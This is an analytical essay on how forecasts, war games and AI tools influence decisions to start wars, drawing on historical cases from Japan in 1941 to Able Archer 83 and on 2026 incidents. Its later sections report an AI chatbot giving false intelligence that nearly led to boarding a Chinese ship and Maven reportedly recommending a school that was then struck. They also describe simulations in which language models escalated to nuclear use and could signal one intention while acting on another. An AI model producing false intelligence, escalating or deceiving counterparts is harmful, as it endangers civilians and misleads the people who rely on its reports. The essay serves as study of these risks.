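Intelligence agencies have long worried that percentages might make leaders overconfident. US analysts often write "likely" instead of "65%", partly because a number could suggest more rigour than the evidence supports. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested the worry about overconfidence on 407 national security officials, most of them senior US officers, and on 3,017 people recruited online.

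In one scenario, ISIS is holding three American aid workers, and US special forces have rehearsed a rescue. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound, and that if they were, the soldiers would "very likely" bring them out alive. Others read 65% and 80% in place of those words. Everyone then rated their support for the raid on a seven-point scale.

Numbers did not make the officials bolder. In a group of 199, average support for the raid fell from 5.33 to 4.52 when the odds were given in numbers rather than words, and support for waiting for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The other 208 officials also read about a drone strike and about aid to local forces, with more and less favourable odds. Numbers lowered their support by only 0.10 across all scenarios, which could easily be chance (p = 0.49), but by 0.92 in the version of the hostage scenario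 that the first group read. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious therefore comes mostly from one scenario, although the online participants were also more cautious overall.

Friedman and colleagues do not settle on a reason. Readers may have multiplied the numbers. A 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of saving them if they are make a 52% chance of success, which sounds much worse than "likely" and "very likely." The scenario also warned everyone that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. Officials might react differently to the same 65% from an AI system known for its accuracy.

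Numbers had a worse effect on the officials who had to produce them. In a second experiment, participants judged 35 statements about world affairs, using either percentages or a fixed list of seven phrases. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases, because they gave more extreme answers. Weak forecasters caused most of this difference, which was not statistically significant among the better half. A planning staff that enters its own probabilities into a simulator could therefore introduce overconfidence before the AI runs.

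### Officials who are too sure already

An accurate forecast could embolden or restrain real leaders, depending on how they judge their chances without it. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected more than 60,000 judgements from 1,894 officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true about 57% of the time. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.280, so they would have done better by answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.250.

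The officials also tended to judge a claim more likely when the question asked about it. Some estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, and others estimated the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110% instead of 100%. A leader who asks "Will the landing succeed?" may therefore get a higher estimate of success than one who asks "Will it fail?"

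If leaders judge attacks as badly as these officials judged statements, a leader who feels 90% sure of success would face a 43% risk of failure. An accurate tool would then prevent many attacks that should never happen, as it does for the leader who starts at 85%. This is a strong argument for giving overconfident governments better forecasts.

The survey, however, measured quick intuitions, mostly about facts, and careful staff work may correct some of the error. Friedman cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found the analysts underconfident. Brief training also reduces overconfidence. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about the mistakes of earlier groups scored 0.274, against 0.291 for those who did not (lower is better), though both scores are worse than the result of answering 50% every time.

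Leaders sometimes knowingly act on modest odds. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 60%, and other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation." In the threshold model, acting at 55% makes sense only if failure is at most about 1.2 times as bad as success is good. That assumption may be reasonable for a raid on one house but would be reckless for an attack that could start a nuclear war.

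### When people follow the machine

A forecast affects a leader's decision only if the leader believes it. Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is rejecting such advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually got advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

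People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. This pattern suggests that a leader who knows a little about AI may defer to it more readily than a novice or an expert, though changing an answer was not always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. People who had done badly in the practice rounds also deferred more, so leaders with little experience of war might rely more on AI than veterans do.

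Military training may make people less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, against 9.0% for the comparison group. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The comparison group took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so some of the gap may come from three more years of exposure to AI.

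The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates how often people rejected the AI's help. The number of trials counted is about what one would expect if every easy round with AI advice were included, so the 45% seems to include people who kept their first answer because the AI agreed with it.

The cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when they read that the AI or analyst had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The advice was equally likely to be right under either description, although Kahn and colleagues treat the difference as a sign of well-judged trust. A government could make the cadets' mistake by trusting a forecaster on invasions because of its excellent record on elections and interest rates, even though it has no record on invasions.

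Reliability can make people careless. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A leader could come to trust an AI forecaster because it was right on hundreds of ordinary questions, then rely on it when it is wrong about a war, much as financial firms trusted risk models that failed in the 2008 crisis.

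People have died because military crews trusted automated systems too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn report that errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of US Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people in 2003, and that crews' habit of relying on the automatic settings made the errors worse. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the USS Vincennes's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

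*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a journal issue on the decision to go to war. That decision can take months and involve many advisers, while identifying an aircraft takes seconds. The extra time makes it possible to catch a machine's error, but it also lets officials keep looking until they find a forecast they like.

### The promise of a quick victory

Military AI could also encourage war by making victory look quick and easy. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that wars often begin when an aggressor believes a new technology will bring rapid success. In 1914, German leaders thought their railways and industry would let them defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia. In 1941, Hitler sent troops deep into the Soviet Union without winter coats. The article warns that AI may be especially tempting because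 it speeds up fighting and could seem to offer a way to eliminate an enemy's leaders at the start of a war.

In the threshold model, expecting small losses from a war has the same effect as escaping the losses. If a leader wrongly believes that the worst outcome would mean a loss of 1.5 instead of 4, the threshold for attacking falls from 80% to 60%. The leader who puts the chance of success at 70% now attacks, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, although the odds have not changed. Expecting small losses also narrows Fearon's bargaining range.

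The historical cases show that hopes of quick victory can go badly wrong, but not how often such hopes cause wars. Nearly all of these cases are wars that disappointed the side expecting an easy win. Measuring the effect would also require studying governments that had a theory of quick victory but held back, and wars that began without such a theory. Brookings acknowledges that rapid victories sometimes happen. Its cases also concern weapons and plans, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasting tools.

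AI has already given commanders some reason to expect faster operations. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in a US Army corps, using the AI targeting system Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the 2003 Iraq war. But finding targets faster does not help a government predict when its enemy will give up. AI forecasts can be optimistic about a short war too, as when models at first predicted rapid containment in the 2026 Iran war.

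An accurate forecast could correct that hope if leaders ask about the whole war. In 2003, the Bush administration assumed that US forces could easily stabilise Iraq after overthrowing Saddam Hussein, and Friedman notes that senior officials made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks. A system asked whether US troops would take Baghdad could have correctly given a very high probability, but the leaders also needed a forecast of the years that followed.

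## How have models and war games fed aggressive decisions?

Governments used models and games to judge wars long before AI could help. Japan's leaders had forecasts of defeat from their own officials months before they attacked the United States. Senior American officials played through the bombing of North Vietnam before President Johnson ordered it. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, used a computer to estimate how vulnerable the Soviet Union was to a surprise attack. In 1999 the US military played a war game called Desert Crossing about what would follow the fall of Saddam Hussein, but the officials who planned the 2003 invasion made little use of it.

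None of these tools is known to have caused a government to enter a war it would otherwise have avoided. More often, leaders rejected a good forecast or used numbers to defend what they already wanted to do. The Soviet case is harder to judge because historians still disagree about how seriously anyone took the computer.

### Japan's forecasts of defeat

In 1940 Japan's cabinet founded the Total War Research Institute to teach promising officials, officers and businessmen how a whole country fights a war. In the summer of 1941 its first class, about 35 men mostly in their thirties, formed a mock cabinet. One played the prime minister and others took ministries such as finance and the navy. They used figures from the ministries and companies they came from. Instructors described how a war with the United States was unfolding, and the students worked out the oil, steel and ships each stage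 would consume. They concluded that Japan would win the early battles but lose merchant ships faster than it could build them, and that it would then lose the war, with the Soviet Union joining its enemies near the end.

The institute reached this conclusion in late August 1941, and the War Ministry and the army's intelligence staff made similar estimates, according to Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026). Prime Minister Konoe and the army minister, Tojo Hideki, heard the students' report. Participants later recalled that Tojo called it a desk exercise and said Japan had not been sure of beating Russia in 1904 either. That was true, but the chief of staff in 1904 had put the odds at fifty-fifty, while the students saw no way to win a long war.

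The army also had its own economists, in a research group under Lieutenant Colonel Akimaru Jiro that compared the war economies of the major powers. By mid-1941 the group had found that the United States and Britain together could produce more than they needed for a long war, while Japan was already close to its limit. In a well-known story, the chief of the army general staff praised the work, said it contradicted national policy, and ordered every copy burned. The economic historian Makino Kuniaki has cast doubt on this story, since he found surviving copies and much of their content was no secret. If he is right, Japan's leaders had no need to suppress the forecast, and they went to war even though they roughly knew its findings.

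They also found something useful in the economists' work, which had identified Britain's reliance on shipping as a weakness that German submarines might exploit. In November 1941 Japan's leaders adopted a plan for ending the war, the "Draft Proposal." Wada's *Japanese Perspective of Total War* discusses it together with the forecasts of a long war. The plan relied on Germany to make Britain give up, after which the United States was supposed to lose the will to fight, leaving Japan with a draw. Because the plan did not require Japan to defeat the United States, a forecast that Japan could not do so did not rule it out.

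Oil also gave Japan's leaders a motive for preventive war. The United States had cut off Japan's supply that summer, and the stockpile would last about two years. Friar Musings writes that in September the military treated a decision made before the emperor as permission to prepare fully for war unless the United States accepted Japan's terms. The official archive JACAR records that on 12 October Konoe invited the foreign, army and navy ministers and the head of the Planning Board to his home to discuss the advantages and disadvantages of war. Tojo refused the American demand to withdraw troops from China. Konoe resigned within days and Tojo replaced him.

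On 5 November the head of the Planning Board, Suzuki Teiichi, gave the emperor and his ministers figures that made the war look just about possible. If Japan captured the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, its oil stocks would fall to 150,000 kilolitres after two years, less than two weeks' wartime use, and then start to recover. Suzuki assumed that Japan would lose between 800,000 and a million tons of shipping a year and build about 600,000. Losses in 1942 were close to that range, but in 1944 they reached nearly four million tons. The army and navy had been preparing for war for months when Suzuki spoke, so his figures probably supported a choice that most of the men in the room had already made.

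In September 1941, officers at the Naval War College in Tokyo used a war game to test the Japanese navy's planned strike on Pearl Harbor. In the first run, the defending team spotted the approaching carriers and inflicted heavy losses. The attackers then changed their route and timing, and in the second run they achieved surprise. The game helped the navy improve its opening attack, but it did not cover the years of war that followed.

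### Vietnam before the bombing

The SIGMA games, which the Pentagon's Joint Staff ran between 1962 and 1967, did cover what would follow. The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* records one held from 6 to 9 April 1964 to test the strategies that the United States was considering. Three teams of about 15 people, drawn from the government, the military and the intelligence agencies, made two rounds of decisions in a growing conflict in Vietnam. Umpires judged the results case by case, without fixed rules.

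A second game followed that September, a few months before sustained bombing of North Vietnam began. The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA II-64 Memorandum from W.Y. Smith to Bundy* shows that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, approved his own participation. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Air Force general Curtis LeMay also took part in the games. The people who saw this forecast would therefore be advising Johnson on whether to bomb.

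The games produced much the same result each time, even as the organisers changed the players, rules and scenarios. War on the Rocks reports that they repeatedly predicted that strategic bombing would lead to a costly quagmire with severe political consequences at home and abroad. The Hoover Institution adds that they correctly predicted the dates when the bombing would begin and Marines would land at Da Nang. The forecast of failure is better evidence of foresight than the dates. A scenario writer may guess a date by luck, and some of the players would help to set the real timetable, but the players had no wish to make the forecast of failure come true.

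Johnson began the bombing campaign, Operation Rolling Thunder, in March 1965. War on the Rocks finds little evidence that the games changed any key decision about Vietnam. Bundy's advice suggests one reason. In a memorandum to Johnson that February, he recommended sustained bombing and put its chance of success between 25% and 75%. He added that "even if it fails, the policy will be worth it", partly because it would answer the charge that the United States had not done all it could.

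In the threshold model, acting on a 25% chance makes sense only if failure is at most a third as bad as success is good. Bundy argued that even trying and failing would be better than not trying. On that view, no forecast of failure, however accurate, could have changed the recommendation. A study of the consequences of failure might have had more effect, since Bundy was thinking of a limited air campaign and the war in the games had been a long one.

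### How the Pentagon counted progress

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, brought civilian analysts into the Pentagon to compare the costs and results of different weapons, a method known as systems analysis. These analysts had little part in the decision to start bombing Vietnam, and two years later they argued against sending more troops, although people often blame the war on the Pentagon's faith in numbers.

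General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam, planned to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, could replace them. In May 1967 Alain Enthoven, the head of the systems analysis office, told McNamara that this could not work. More than 80% of the larger firefights his office had examined began with an organised enemy attack, so the other side could limit its losses by fighting less often, however many Americans were there. Westmoreland had asked for as many as 200,000 more troops, and Johnson approved roughly a quarter of that. Enthoven's analysis was one of several arguments against the full request, which would also have required an unpopular call-up of reservists.

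The Hamlet Evaluation System had a worse effect. From January 1967, American advisers filled in a monthly form for each of more than 12,000 hamlets in South Vietnam, with nine questions about security and nine about development. A computer turned the answers into grades from A, the most secure, to E, with a separate category for hamlets under Viet Cong control. Many advisers covered dozens of hamlets, spoke no Vietnamese and relied on local officials. Their job was also to make the programme they were grading succeed.

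In late 1967, while the Johnson administration was trying to persuade Americans that the war was going well, officials announced that about two-thirds of South Vietnam's people lived in reasonably secure areas. At the end of January 1968, the communists attacked more than a hundred towns and cities in the Tet Offensive. Officials had used the village grades to support a claim about the future, but even honest grades would not have predicted the offensive, because they measured current conditions in the villages and did not measure what the enemy planned to do next.

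A later version of the system affected decisions more directly. From 1970, the computer combined the answers into a fractional score and rounded it to a letter grade, and military planners saw only the grade. Two hamlets with almost the same score could therefore get different grades, and the one with the lower grade was more likely to be bombed. The economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin compared such hamlets in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018) and found that bombing increased Viet Cong activity.

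### The forgotten war game about Iraq

Desert Crossing took place over three days in June 1999 at the offices of a consulting firm in Virginia. General Anthony Zinni, whose command covered the Middle East, wanted to know what the United States should do if Saddam Hussein's government fell. About 70 people from the military, the State Department, the White House and the intelligence agencies discussed how that might happen and what would come next.

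The participants concluded that a new government might not bring stability. Iraq could split along ethnic and religious lines, rivals could fight for power, and neighbours, especially Iran, might interfere. The United States would need a detailed political plan as well as troops, and it might struggle to leave. The planners had assumed a force of around 400,000, but the United States invaded in March 2003 with fewer than half that number. Much of what the participants had feared happened within a few years.

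Zinni had retired by then. He later said that when an invasion began to look likely, he called his old command and told staff to get Desert Crossing out again, but they had never heard of it. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, thought the existing war plan used far too many troops and had pressed for a smaller, faster force, so few people in his Pentagon supported a study built around the old plan.

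In January 2003 the National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the whole US government, warned that Iraq was a deeply divided society and that its groups might turn to violence against one another after Saddam's fall. This new warning reached senior officials before the invasion, giving them two similar forecasts from different sources. The second did no more than the first to delay the war, so a lost file does not fully explain why the forecasts had so little effect.

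Desert Crossing was also a weaker test of the invasion than it now seems. Participants spent much of their time on ways Saddam might fall without an American attack, such as a coup or his death. The planners had set the number of troops at 400,000 from the start, so the game did not show that a force of that size would have kept order.

### The KGB's computer

In Japan and Iraq, leaders attacked after hearing that the results could be disastrous. The KGB's computer program raised a different danger, that a weakening state might strike first because it had convinced itself it was about to be attacked. Most of what outsiders know about the program comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that advised the White House. The board reviewed hundreds of secret documents and interviewed more than 75 American and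 British officials.

The program was called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The copy of the board's report at the National Archives describes how it worked. The KGB developed it in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979. Its database held 40,000 weighted elements, covering the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning agency sent secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

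VRYAN combined all this into a single number for Soviet strength. The program's experts fixed American strength at 100 and read the Soviet score against it:

| Soviet score (United States = 100) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | Safe, with a desirable margin |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | Calculated position by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. One partly censored passage refers to a pre-emptive attack within weeks of such a drop. But the board found no sign that VRYAN was connected to military plans, or that the Politburo, the small group that ruled the Soviet Union, had made any contingency plan based on its results. The board could not say how much the model influenced the Politburo, which reportedly received the model's findings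 once a month.

The score measured Soviet weakness, which the analysts treated as a sign of danger because they assumed that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively stronger. A poor harvest or a fall in currency reserves could therefore bring the Soviet Union closer to the danger line even if Washington's intentions had not changed. Weights taken from the Second World War were also a doubtful guide to a nuclear war, which might be over before factories and labour reserves made any difference.

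The fear had some basis, though. American simulations designed to resemble VRYAN suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. Those roughly 1,500 warheads could still destroy every large American city, so an American president would have had good reason not to attack. The board thought a model that quantified the balance of power may have appealed to Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers.

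*A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer 1997), a study for the CIA, reports that the KGB used a computer program in early 1981 to assess world trends. Perhaps the program's most important result was that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. This was a broad forecast of decline, with no date for an attack. That May, however, the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, told a closed meeting of officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear strike. Fischer says the origins of the alert are unclear. Andropov had other reasons for alarm, including a large American arms build-up and the new missiles that NATO planned to place in Europe.

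### Agents told to look for an attack

Andropov wanted the KGB to find concrete signs of the attack he feared, and in 1981 it began the intelligence effort that became known as Operation RYAN. In February 1983 KGB stations in NATO countries received a standing order to watch for preparations for an attack. They had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new, which the KGB had never required before.

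Some of the signs made sense, such as activity at missile sites. Others included the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings. Agents in London had to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. The East German version of the list added crowded car parks at government buildings, guests suddenly leaving official dinners, and museums sending their collections away.

Signs like these are nearly worthless if they are almost as common in peacetime. Suppose blood drives take place in 90% of ordinary weeks and in every week before an attack. If the chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000, news of a blood drive would raise it to only about 1.1 in 1,000. But the London station reported a local appeal for blood donors because blood drives were on its list, and in March 1984 Moscow singled out that report as especially interesting.

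Officers in London did not believe an attack was coming, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They sent alarming reports anyway, because headquarters demanded material and praised those who supplied it. That same March, the station sent Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". The cable did not name its source, as was KGB custom, so headquarters could not tell that it came from a newspaper.

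The advisory board described a cycle in which worried leaders asked for more reports, which then made them more worried. Officers could feed this cycle without lying. Each could report something true, such as a blood drive or a missile exercise, and leave Moscow to judge its importance, while Moscow took the number of reports as a sign that its fears were justified. An AI system would make the same mistake if it counted every report as new evidence and did not account for Moscow's own orders having produced them.

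### How close did Able Archer come to war?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In that year's scenario, Soviet troops invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway and then attacked West Germany, and NATO's first nuclear strikes failed to stop them. The exercise also tested new procedures and simulated a move from normal readiness to a general alert. In February, the KGB had told its stations that an attack would probably come disguised as manoeuvres or training.

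Parts of the Soviet military took steps they had previously taken only in crises. The National Archives copy of the 1990 report describes helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Between 4 and 10 November, air units cancelled almost all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. They also put some aircraft on 30-minute alert around the clock. The board concluded that some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO attack. It said relations may have been on a "hair trigger", but that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge. US intelligence saw no sign of the mobilisation that would normally come before a major war.

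The historian Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the danger is largely a myth, drawing on East German, Czechoslovak and other archives and on interviews with former Soviet officials. Warsaw Pact intelligence knew the exercise's script in advance. A well-placed East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war, and Soviet officers were monitoring the communications NATO would have used to release its weapons. When the Politburo met on 15 November, it discussed domestic matters. By Miles's account, the military alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear use, and leaders who feared a disguised attack would hardly have relaxed then.

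Miles also doubts that RYAN could have set off a panic, because in 1983 it was still a research project. A month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German colleagues that the central decisions about RYAN had not yet been made. The list of 292 signs was not final until 1986, and the East German spy chief Markus Wolf considered the project a waste of time. Miles argues that much of the story of a near-war comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer and British double agent.

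This seems to contradict the American report, in which the KGB had been running VRYAN since 1979. But the two accounts may partly concern different systems, since a model that compared the strength of two countries could have been working while the KGB was still developing a computer system to recognise an attack from hundreds of signs. If so, VRYAN could have added to a general fear of American superiority, but nobody has shown that a computer raised the alarm in November 1983.

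The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington that obtains and publishes secret records, argues that the Soviet fear was real. It published texts of Andropov's 1981 speeches, which support much of what Gordievsky had said about RYAN. Days after Able Archer, Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov wrote in *Pravda* that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from real preparations for an attack. But the group accepts that there is no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent.

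Both sides sometimes cite the same witness. In July 1981 Andropov told the East German security minister that the United States was preparing for war but unwilling to start one. Miles quotes this to show that Andropov understood American caution. The National Security Archive also quotes his next words, "Maybe I am wrong." General Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces, told one interviewer that commanders knew NATO was only holding an exercise. He told another that his unit had gone on combat alert. Both statements can be true, because officers may prepare for an attack they think unlikely.

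Miles's evidence makes it unlikely that Soviet leaders were close to ordering a strike, but it is weaker on what might have happened if the West had reacted. Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) reports that in a 1989 memorandum he asked what might have happened if US forces had begun precautionary preparations. Signals intelligence showed that one Soviet air army's alert had included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, rejects the idea that the memorandum proves a near miss.

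The argument over Able Archer 83 continues. In November 2025, the National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* published records that the US State Department had quietly removed from its official history, and stressed the Soviet military's fear of a first strike. Fraise et al. (2023) reviewed both sides in *Able Archer* and found that the question needs more research. Much of the best evidence is probably in Russian archives that historians cannot use.

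The 1990 report's practical lesson holds whichever side is right. In 1984 American analysts had told the president that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wanted them to set out several explanations and estimate the probability of each and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose analysts thought there was a 90% chance that the Soviet alarm was propaganda and a 10% chance that it was real, and that dismissing a real fear would do 100 times as much harm as taking propaganda seriously. The expected harm would be 0.1 × 100 = 10 from dismissing the alarm and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from taking it seriously, so it would be sensible to take it seriously even though it was probably propaganda.

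### What part the tools played

| Tool | What it showed | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute and army studies | Defeat in a long war | Sound warning, set aside |
| Japan's oil and shipping figures | War just about possible | Supported a choice largely made |
| SIGMA games | Bombing leads to a quagmire | Sound warning, overruled |
| Systems analysis, 1967 | More troops would not wear the enemy down | Sound warning, partly followed |
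| Hamlet Evaluation System | Most people live in secure areas | Defended existing policy, later guided air strikes |
| Desert Crossing | Disorder after Saddam | Sound warning, forgotten or ignored |
| VRYAN | Soviet strength falling towards a danger line | Probably added to fear, but no attack followed |

The clearest case of a tool causing violence is the later hamlet system, which affected where bombs fell in a war already under way. Nothing in the table caused a decision to start a war. The sound warnings failed for different reasons, and greater accuracy would have helped in few of these cases. Tojo doubted that a study could predict a war, and a forecaster with a proven record might have eased that doubt. But Bundy was prepared to accept failure, and Rumsfeld wanted a different kind of war.

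Four well-known cases cannot show how common these patterns are. Historians remember SIGMA and Desert Crossing because the wars went badly, as forecast. Pessimistic forecasts that proved wrong get less attention. Before the 1991 Gulf War, some American estimates of US casualties ran to many thousands, but fewer than 300 Americans died. Leaders who overrule a pessimistic model are sometimes right, but nobody has counted how often.

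Cases in which a war game persuaded leaders to drop an attack are even harder to find, because the public may never learn of the game or the planned attack. One possible example is Proud Prophet, a secret American game in June 1983 in which limited nuclear strikes escalated into a simulated war that killed hundreds of millions. The political scientist Paul Bracken, who took part, says it led officials to abandon the idea of fighting a limited nuclear war.

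In early 1940 German generals war-gamed an attack on France through the Ardennes forest, and the games helped convince the army's chief of staff, Franz Halder, that a plan he had resisted could work. The games helped the generals choose a plan that defeated France in six weeks, but they did not cause the invasion, because Hitler was already determined to attack.

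## How has AI performed in real and simulated crises?

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an AI chatbot had misidentified its cargo. On the first day of that war, American missiles had killed more than 100 children at a school that an AI system had reportedly recommended as a target. Both cases depended on facts about the present, such as what a ship carries or what a building is used for. Evidence on how AI handles threats, bluffs and deadlines comes from simulations. In these, language models have often turned to nuclear weapons, sometimes under rules that rewarded escalation.

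### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported for CNN on 18 September that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

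The analyst then used AI again to write up this finding as a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The report looked like any other, so readers had little reason to suspect that its central claim came from a chatbot. The KGB's unsourced cable from London had misled Moscow in a similar way in 1984.

As the military prepared to intercept the ship, armed personnel got ready to board and aircraft took off. Then someone looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report and found the mistake, and the military called off the operation. Schuler and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) credit officials with finding the mistake, but The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst. A safeguard worked, though very late, if a planned review caught the error,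 but the military was lucky if one person happened to notice it.

The whole account comes from anonymous sources. Four people told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship. Two described the preparations to board, and the other two said aircraft were in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war." CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

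The remark about war is one person's judgement, and an earlier case suggests that such a mistake need not lead to fighting. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none, and the accusation led to a bitter diplomatic quarrel. Intelligence agencies made that mistake without using a chatbot, but China had agreed to the search, whereas in 2026 armed Americans were preparing to board a ship during a war.

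CNN also found that different parts of the US military and intelligence community use different AI systems and safety procedures, and that they share no standard for checking the systems' output. Another unit could therefore make the same mistake.

### Maven and the school at Minab

Palantir's Maven targeting system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes'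 *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*.

President Trump at first blamed Iran. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it delayed a review of the intelligence (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN). In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

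AI's role is therefore known mainly through press reports. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the unreleased review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. It also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. AI is the only cause given in Erfan's headline, which goes further than the officials did.

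An outdated image could have misled a human analyst too, but AI may have made the mistake less likely to be caught. Erfan writes that the military relied on the system for work that used to take analysts hours, and that cuts had gutted the office responsible for protecting civilians.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, CEO of Claude's maker, Anthropic, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he also believed a human had made the final decision. A human decision is compatible with Bloomberg's account, since a person can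 approve a target that software recommended without having time to check it.

Maven, like the later Hamlet Evaluation System in Vietnam, affected where bombs fell in a war that leaders had already chosen to fight. None of these accounts suggests that an AI forecast persuaded the US government to attack Iran.

AI also helped people on the other side look for targets. Schuler reports that Anthropic stopped an Iran-linked user who had built a program with Claude to track American naval positions from public information. The material included identifiers for ships and aircraft, and details of US military personnel.

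### Three models in a nuclear crisis

The best detailed record of how AI reasons through a confrontation comes from an experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

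The two fictional states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, and the other had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. The crises included a race for minerals, a test of an alliance and a fear that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack.

In each turn, a model first assessed the crisis, then forecast the rival's next action, and finally chose both a public signal of what it intended to do and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at once, so neither saw the other's choice until the turn was over. Payne could then compare each forecast with the rival's action, and each signal with the model's own.

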